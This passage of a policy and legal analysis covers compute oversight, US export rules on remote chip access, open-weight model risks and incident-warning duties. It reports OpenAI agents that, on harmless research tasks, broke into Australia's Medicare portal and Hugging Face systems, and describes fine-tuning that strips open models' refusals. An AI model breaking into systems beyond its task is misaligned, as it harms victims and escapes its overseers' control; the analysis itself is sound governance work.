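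Even telling kinds of job apart is less reliable than test results suggest. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy from technical data alone. The researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable, and the software is wrong 5% of the time. It will flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs, along with about 50 that are not reportable.

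Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use. That rating covers only whether the technology exists, and it assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has limited skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running its own model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

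For preventing misuse, identity checks and good records therefore look more useful than a high compute threshold. (Chips may one day let customers prove facts about a job without revealing the rest, but that technology is still unproven at this scale.)

### What the law now requires

The United States came close to a general identity rule. An executive order of October 2023 required providers to report foreign customers who trained frontier models, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry it out. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The rule would also have let the government make providers cut off foreign accounts, or a whole jurisdiction, with a record of cyberattacks through American services.

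President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. This did not automatically end the proposal for identity checks, which also rested on an order from January 2021. But the proposal was still not final in mid-2025, so it was not binding.

Export control has gone further. Even before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to a company with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

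A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives a restricted company more than a set amount of computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if their data centre starts serving such a company. Operators already serving one have 90 days to get a licence.

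The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 chips. Because the limit is on speed, the customer can't avoid it by keeping the rental short. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, but a company might still avoid the limit by renting less than that amount from each of several unlinked ones.

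The rule also creates something close to a know-your-customer duty. The exporter must tell the buyer to follow BIS's customer-check guidance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS also expects the exporter to keep records of the data centre's checks. Katten says that if the data centre won't supply enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a forbidden use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may have to find out about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not allow.

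The rule is poorly suited to preventing catastrophic misuse. A German extremist, an American extortion gang or a Chinese criminal with one server could all rent chips without reaching the rule's limit or falling within its list of countries. But the rule will probably produce ownership records that investigators could use after an attack.

Congress has been trying to close the same gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). It would extend export controls to remote use of American technology that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include similar language in the annual defence bill as part of the AI Overwatch Act, according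 to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The same package would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring.

A statute would give BIS clearer legal authority over remote access to chips. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that the bureau had no authority to require a licence for such access. The November rule avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips themselves rather than for renting them out, but a data centre operator might challenge whether BIS's authority over chips extends that far.

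| US measure | What it would require or allow | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule, 2024 | Identity checks on all foreign cloud customers | Proposal, unfinished in mid-2025; the order behind its reports on AI training revoked |
| November 2026 export rule | Licences for chips in data centres serving large restricted customers, with customer checks | Binding since 19 November |
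| Remote Access Security Act | Power to control remote access to American chips | Passed by the House only |
| AI Overwatch Act | Limits on remote access by Chinese AI companies; no sales of the newest chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
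| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports by cloud providers of suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in June 2026 |

The Cloud Security Act comes closest to addressing misuse, but *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes reporting under it as voluntary. A provider that noticed suspicious activity and did not report it would not violate the Act.

In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents, which covers part of the securer's role. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including cloud services, to alert the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It also rules out any general duty to monitor customers. Neither law makes identity checks depend on the amount of compute.

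China's Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 goes further on identity checks. It requires internet companies, among others, to check who their customers are and to refuse service to those who won't cooperate. That could include small customers whom the American rule doesn't cover, though an identity check doesn't reveal what a customer intends to compute.

### Who is in charge of a data centre in Malaysia?

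Malaysia shows how these powers are divided when American chips are housed in another country. It is one of five countries where the November rule newly requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

The operator controls day-to-day access because it decides which customers to accept. But the United States now has a say over large Chinese customers through its licences, and Nvidia has added its own condition. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the company will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies. Malaysia has concentrated on the hardware, and since July 2025 has required a permit to export American AI chips or send them through its ports. Renting out a chip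 that stays in Johor, however, is not an export.

Malaysian officials can inspect the building under Malaysian law, but American officials have no general right to enter it. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue that tracking chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical unless the two governments formally cooperate, because it would require access to company records and perhaps on-site inspections. BIS can make inspections a condition of a licence, but it is short of money and staff. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited private auditors do much of the checking, although no accreditation system exists yet.

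Inspections can also fail. American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and setting up dummy servers, with copied serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Software may help, and Nvidia now requires specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install a program that can show where its chips are. But a criminal can still use a chip that is where it should be. Avellar and Grunewald suggest learning about use by auditing how much computing power a provider has given each customer, which nobody yet does for export control.

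In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The government could use this information to compile the register of large facilities that a diligent host state needs, but would not learn from it who the customers are. The United States, meanwhile, gave up one source of information when the November rule abolished a programme for approved data centres abroad, whose members had to keep inventories and report twice a year.

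The operator can switch a customer off immediately, and Malaysia can order it to do so or send in the police. If the operator is an American cloud company, the United States can put pressure on the parent company, much as it made Anthropic withdraw access to its models in June. If the operator is Malaysian, the United States can fine it, refuse it new chips or seek to extradite its managers, but none of these would stop an attack tonight. E should therefore call the Malaysian government first, and the American government as well if an American company runs the machines.

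Governments can settle some of this before they allow the chips in. Under plans announced in May 2025 for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 would build the site and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, would operate it. The United States could then give orders to the operators, while the United Arab Emirates would keep control of the building and its power supply. But this division of commercial roles does not establish which government must answer E's call.

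### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Supporters of compute oversight can answer the privacy objection well for frontier training, but much less well for misuse. Frontier training customers are a few large companies, privacy law mainly protects individuals, and the provider already has most of the data in its billing records. An attacker, however, may need only one server, so a check that catches attackers must also cover students, small businesses and researchers. Critics made this complaint about the 2024 proposal to identify every foreign customer, which they also thought would do little against cyberattacks.

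Foreign customers also have reason for distrust because governments may use oversight to spy. Heim and colleagues note that Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, and that in 2022 the United States used its surveillance powers to make Microsoft give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They suggest that when a customer is in a closely allied country, providers report to that country's government.

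A reasonable compromise would be for providers to verify customers' identities without routinely inspecting their work. Anyone renting a server powerful enough to run a dangerous model would have to prove who they are, as they would to open a bank account. The provider would keep the records itself and hand them over only under a legal order or in an emergency defined by law. It would look at content only if it had a specific reason, such as a credible warning from E. This would miss an attacker with a convincing false identity, but it would make anonymous attacks harder.

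The cost objection is weaker for big providers, which already collect names, payment details and usage. Small providers have fewer customers to spread the expense across. Scanning content would cost providers of any size far more than checking identities. False alarms also cost money, because someone has to investigate the 50 innocent customers in the example above, some of whom may leave.

Whether customers would move to laxer countries depends on what they need. A company that wants thousands of the best chips has few alternatives, because the November rule applies to American chips in every country. Heim and colleagues suggest using the same leverage to form a club of countries that could buy advanced chips only if they supervised their providers. In the long run, though, such pressure gives excluded countries a reason to make their own chips, and the club would lose its leverage over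 them.

A criminal who needs one server can choose among many small providers, and some governments may attract business by requiring few checks on customers, as others have with low taxes. American rules alone therefore won't be enough. Heim and colleagues suggest the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering, as a model for common standards. Until such standards exist, strict countries will drive some dangerous customers to lax ones, but they will also make the lax countries easier to identify.

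## Who answers for an open-weight model after its release?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the compute provider may be the only company left that could notice or stop an attack. No law clearly assigns the developer's other duties to anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how developers should handle such releases. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. It leaves open who is responsible when somebody alters a published model to do harm.

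### What publication changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could only have published corrected weights and hoped that people would switch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and put gpt-oss-120b's downloads at over three million a month.

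Casper and colleagues say that people have already trained away the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models. Most attackers don't need the skill to do this themselves, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

| Task | Hosted model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | Developer | Compute provider, in part; nobody if users own their chips |
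| Cutting off an attacker | Developer | Compute provider or police |
| Repairing a safeguard | Developer, for all users at once | Developer can offer a new version; each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer | Download sites can remove the file; existing copies keep working |
| Identifying the attacker | Developer's account records | Compute provider's records, if there are any |

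Download sites such as Hugging Face could check who downloads the most dangerous files. But they also host altered copies, and Tse and colleagues note that re-uploaded versions do not reliably keep the original's restrictions on use.

The compute provider's role may also be temporary. The largest open models need more hardware than most people own, so their users often rent it. However, in *Open-weight models*, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. A criminal willing to wait that long could avoid renting.

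### One decision, made in advance

Little can be done to prevent misuse once a model's weights are public, so the developer must meet nearly all of its preventive duty before release. It has to ask what a capable attacker could turn the model into, which is a different question from how the model behaves at release.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst harm an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had good engineers and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering forbidden requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. Then they trained one version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking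 exercises.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its High danger level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored slightly above o3 once and below it otherwise. It never beat o3 at hacking, and neither model completed a simulated network attack without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High.

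This is a much better test than counting refusals, though OpenAI again evaluated its own product. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get further. The test also used 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available when someone invents better ones.

Tse and colleagues now want every developer of a near-frontier open model to run worst-case tests of this kind and to set lower danger thresholds than for a hosted model. They also recommend releasing in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then other users got hosted access, and Z.ai released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. During the first two stages, Z.ai could still decide not to release the weights.

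Government testers usually examine an open-weight model after its release, when they can warn defenders but can no longer prevent the release. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute said it would test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, once the weights were public.

### How long do defenders have?

In May, Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

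AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier in computer attacks, based on tests published in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was itself behind the frontier, so its lag in long attacks is more than seven months.

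Other tests had similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a closed model from February, four months before GLM-5.2's release, but that its overall ability matched that of a closed model from December. The Decoder reported that the two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks but far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In October, Epoch AI found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index.

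If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, defenders will have that long to prepare between the first closed model with a new attack skill and an open model with the same skill that anyone can use without supervision. The time helps only defenders who know about the skill and can use the closed model to find their own weaknesses, which E's hospitals probably can't do.

The lag is an average of past cases, so it does not show when a particular skill will spread. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI warned that its own figures do not predict whether or when open models will repeat it. Epoch AI's October finding, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before that jump.

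Open models are also cheaper to attack with. AISI estimates that a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. Open models can also do damage without leading the field. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

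### Can safeguards survive in the file?

The best hope for a lasting safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion fragments of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in some cases, a small classifier that checked the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training.

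The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the dangerous subjects and equally well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million word fragments of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with a request, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied information. The models were also far too small to compete with the leading ones, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for real danger.

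OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that reducing the biological material in its training data made no clear difference to the model's performance in biology. This doesn't really contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since OpenAI had reused an existing filter and only roughly halved several biology datasets, which may have left enough material for the model to learn just as much.

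Research in 2026 has clarified the limits of filtering but done less to remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and poorly for narrow topics or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. They regard it as an open question whether filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This uncertainty matters because the evidence of danger is strongest for hacking.

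The main alternative is to remove knowledge from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best such methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Tse and colleagues also cite attacks that recovered the supposedly removed knowledge by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. A newer idea is to train certain abilities into separate parts of the model and leave those parts out of the published file, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

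*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a middle course on open weights. It describes safeguards built into the model as promising but early-stage, and says that developers who want to publish should accept work on these safeguards as part of being open. A developer that publishes a model with dangerous hacking skills currently has no reliable way to keep those skills from attackers.

### Public good, proliferation, or added risk?

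Supporters of open release see it as a public good and a check on concentrated power. Outsiders can examine a published model for hidden flaws and do safety research that needs the weights. Hospitals can run it without sending patients' data abroad, and communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models strengthens their case, since no government can switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded.

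Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

Opponents see publishing a dangerous model as proliferation that nobody can undo. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a release can weaken safeguards that the publisher had no part in building.

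The middle position judges a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it would make possible beyond what people can already do using search engines, other open models and closed models whose safeguards they can get around. This is sensible for most releases, because withholding a model protects nobody if its capabilities are already widely available. Part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that, on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well.

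The marginal test is weak because small steps add up. Suppose the test allows each new open model to be 5% more capable than the best one already available. After 15 such releases, capability has doubled, yet every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers must also weigh absolute risk. Tse and colleagues therefore keep fixed red lines that no model may cross.

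The result of the marginal test also depends on what an open model is compared with. Tse and colleagues would require only light checks for open models well below the closed frontier. But developers of closed models at that frontier can monitor use and ban users, and these safeguards are missing once a model is published. As the frontier rises, an open model could be well below it and still be able to shut down a hospital.

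Whether a release is acceptable also depends on whose safety counts. Tse and colleagues say that a release becomes unacceptable when the danger exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model may be acceptable in one country and not in another. But a developer cannot publish weights only for well-defended countries. If the developer in D considers only D's hospitals, it will underestimate the danger to the hospitals in E.

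### The law on open releases

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence from preparing the technical documentation it requires of others. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk, in which case the developer must do the same testing, risk reduction and incident reporting as the maker of a hosted model.

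However, most leading open models may fall outside the stricter rules. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10^24 operations for gpt-oss-120b, 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. All three are below the 10^25 threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and far below California's threshold of 10^26. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, and newer open models may be larger.

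The duties are also hard to meet after publication, because a developer can't report an incident it never hears about. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model can become its legal provider, generally if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who does only that generally wouldn't become the provider.

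American federal policy mostly encourages open release. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models as national strategy, and export controls generally do not cover published technology. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models while exempting open ones, but the Trump administration dropped it. The new voluntary review of frontier models leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web, so it misses the releases for which a check beforehand matters most.

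China also promotes open models, and its binding rules for AI services do not clearly cover a file that people download and run themselves. In a published framework, China's national cybersecurity standards committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and name prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues cite the framework with approval, but it is non-binding guidance. Chinese developers publish many of the leading open models, so a binding Chinese rule on testing before release would probably do more to prevent misuse than a European one.

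### Could the home state be in breach?

Suppose State D lets its developer publish a model's weights, and two years later criminals in State A use a copy with its safeguards removed to shut down hospitals in State E. E's claim against D would have to rest on the disputed duty of prevention. No state seems to have brought such a claim over an open-weight model.

If the duty exists, publication is in one way easier to judge than the use of a hosted model. The decision to publish was made in D, by a company under D's control, at a known time. A court would ask what D knew or should have known then:

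- If a public institute in D had run worst-case tests and found no serious danger, D would have a good defence, even if attackers later found a way to make the model dangerous.
- If nobody in D's government had looked, D would be in a weaker position, since the authorities on due diligence expect a state to find out about serious risks.
- If D's own testers had reported that the model could take over hospital networks, and D had no power to delay the release or chose not to use it, E would have its strongest case.

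D would surely reply that the criminals could have used another country's model. In its Srebrenica judgment, which partly answers this argument, the International Court of Justice said that a state cannot escape its duty to prevent genocide by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. This reasoning suits open models well, because otherwise every home state could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But the court was applying the Genocide Convention. It also refused compensation because nobody had shown that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the killings, and E would face the same difficulty.

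A state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach of international law, so D also could not defend itself by arguing that its constitution protects publication, even if it does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but whether this extends to model weights is unsettled.

After the release, D would still have a duty, but only over what it can still influence. D could warn other countries, share what its testers know about the model's methods, press download sites to remove stripped copies, and stop the developer from publishing a more dangerous successor. If a download site is based in another country, that country could order the removal more easily than D could.

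E's own conduct would also matter. If its government and hospitals run the same model because it is free and nobody can switch it off, D can say that E accepted the risk along with the benefit. That argument would be weak if D had concealed its test results. E's most promising complaint is probably that D never assessed the danger to other countries before allowing the release, because E could make it without proving which copy of which model the criminals used.

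## Who must act, and whom must they tell, once harm is under way?

Once an attack has begun, country E needs somebody to cut the attacker off before anyone settles who should have prevented it. Companies can usually act first, because they control the accounts and the machines, but few binding rules set how quickly they must act or whom they must tell. Two incidents in the summer of 2026, both involving OpenAI agents, are the best public evidence of how such warnings get passed on.

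### From the first sign to the first help

If criminals are using a hosted model against E's hospitals, the response goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody notices. The hospitals see failing computers but not who is behind them. The developer may see the account and its requests without recognising the victim.
2. The hospitals disconnect the affected machines. They need nobody's permission, but they lose whatever those machines were doing for patients.
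3. The developer closes the account, or the compute provider shuts down the rented machine. If they refuse, their governments can order them to, as long as national law provides the power.
4. Whoever has learned something warns the others, including further possible victims and the companies the attacker may turn to next.
5. Other states and companies send E records, technical findings or specialists.

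If the attackers run an open-weight model on rented chips, the compute provider or the police in host state B must take the third step. If the attackers own their chips, that responsibility belongs to the police alone.

The steps can conflict. Closing an account at once stops the harm done through it, but also alerts the attacker, who may move elsewhere before anyone has found the other victims. Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 spying campaign says the company spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. That compromise seems defensible for a spying campaign. If a hospital's ventilators were failing, ten days would be far too long to wait before closing any account the company already knew about.

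Records can also disappear while people argue about who may see them. To address this, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 parties, requires each party to run a 24-hour contact point. A party that is preparing a formal request to see data can ask another party to have the data preserved for at least 60 days. The network is for criminal investigations and does not oblige anyone to warn a victim.

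### Eighty-four days in Canberra's case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given it the harmless task of researching medical spending. According to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent obtained public and non-public data from the portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

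Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, divides the delay into two failures. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion, on 11 August, and another 30 to notify Australia, on 10 September. (His total of 84 days mixes American and Australian dates. On Australian dates alone it is 83.)

The first delay occurred because OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion, which it found only because it had started to review past test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. The second delay, in telling the government, is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the intrusion. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI said it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. The company now says it should have shared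 preliminary findings sooner. That is surely right, since Australia could have taken a website offline without a full account.

The warning was an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the intrusion. Anyone else might have found the same weakness in that time. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. A call between Australia's signals intelligence agency and OpenAI's security team in San Francisco was set for 22 September.

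So Australia was responsible for some of the delay. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact, which may have been fair for this portal, and its security staff concentrated on finding and fixing the flaw. But a public inbox was a poor place to send the warning. Stone points out that OpenAI had staff in Australia and a lobbying firm with contacts in ministers' offices.

A rule on warning needs separate deadlines for telling the victim privately and for telling the public. On 18 September, a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Such a request can be reasonable because publicity before a repair can attract attackers, but a government may also want silence to avoid embarrassment.

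OpenAI also decided for itself which intrusions were serious enough to disclose. Its agents had reached systems at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. The company judged that a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its threshold because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That judgment may be correct, but Australia would have difficulty checking it because OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

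### The victim noticed first

In July the order was reversed. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it confirmed this publicly five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to Smalley and Greig. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

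Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI held the records that would show who. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the evidence and the victim had noticed nothing. A duty to warn must therefore require developers to tell any victim they discover, and to have someone who will check the logs the same day a victim contacts them. Both companies in the July case are based in the United States, so it tests communication between companies much more than between states.

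Neither incident was misuse by a malicious user. OpenAI had set the tasks, and nobody there is known to have wanted the intrusions. Both incidents are still test cases for the duties to detect and warn, because a victim cannot tell from outside whether the intruder is a criminal, a spy or an AI agent exceeding its instructions, and needs the same warning in each case.

The incidents are weaker evidence on how quickly a developer would notice a criminal customer. These agents worked inside OpenAI without the safeguards that apply to the public, and the company monitors customers separately. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. A criminal would also be trying to hide, which OpenAI was not. The 30-day delay after discovery is more troubling for misuse cases, because it did not depend on how hard the intrusion was to find.

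### Is there a duty to warn?

The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on preventing transboundary harm contain the clearest general rule. Article 16 requires a state to prepare contingency plans for emergencies, in cooperation where appropriate with the states likely to be harmed. Article 17 requires the state of origin, in an emergency, to notify those states "without delay and by the most expeditious means" available and give them all relevant information.

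But the Articles probably don't cover AI misuse, because their condition about physical consequences is so hard to meet. The Medicare breach may not have been an emergency either, since the agent's access had ended long before OpenAI found the breach. Article 17 also binds the state, which can't pass on information it doesn't have. For such a duty to work, home state D must first require its developers to report to it.

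Nuclear law has a more complete model. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station discovered the fallout two days later. By September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Its main parts would translate to AI roughly as follows:

- The duty covers accidents at facilities run by private companies under a state's jurisdiction or control, as well as by the state itself. An equivalent for AI would cover both the developer in D and the data centre in B.
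- The state must notify "forthwith" those countries that the accident may physically affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It gives the time, place and nature of the accident first and supplies the rest as it becomes available. OpenAI did the opposite when it waited for a full account.
- Every party names a contact point, and these must be reachable at all times. This simple rule might have saved Australia most of the nine days.
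- The affected state can ask for further information, and the state of origin must respond promptly as far as it reasonably can.

The comparison has limits. A neighbouring country with instruments can measure radiation for itself, as Sweden did, but the victim of a data theft may not recognise any trace of it. A reactor's operator also knows roughly where the wind is carrying the radiation, while a developer may have to search months of records to learn which countries an attacker reached. The convention makes notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military and intelligence uses of AI. Under the convention, the country where an accident happened is also the first to judge whether it matters to other countries.

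The existing AI rules set faster deadlines than OpenAI met, but they send the reports to other recipients.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
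| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |

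The EU's AI Act requires only that reports be made "without undue delay", while the Code sets specific deadlines. The Code also asks for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. Australia lacked an early, incomplete report followed by corrections.

All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. Under the EU's five-day limit, a report on the Medicare breach would have been due by 16 August, but the 54 days before discovery would not have counted. A company that rarely checks its logs can therefore discover incidents late and still meet its reporting deadlines. The rules need to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them.

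These rules also probably didn't cover this breach. The EU's rules apply only to models on the European market, and this agent was internal. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but a break-in at someone else's portal doesn't by itself meet that definition.

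Even when an incident must be reported, the warning might not reach the victim. The European developer reports to EU authorities and the Californian one to state authorities, but neither law clearly obliges anyone to warn E. California's law lets officials send reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. Ordinary data-breach laws don't solve this, because they generally require notice from the organisation that holds the data, which can't give it until it knows about the breach.

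There is a good argument for requiring reports only above a threshold, such as evidence that a model got past an access control, and for setting deadlines by severity. Early warnings may often be wrong, and there may be too many for agencies to handle. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if a company reported every odd web request, the important ones would be hard to find. These concerns do not justify withholding a case that the company's own security team has already written up as an intrusion.

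### What Australia has done about it

In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "legal consequences", Hall reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. Australia has since produced recommendations and plans for a law, but it has not penalised OpenAI.

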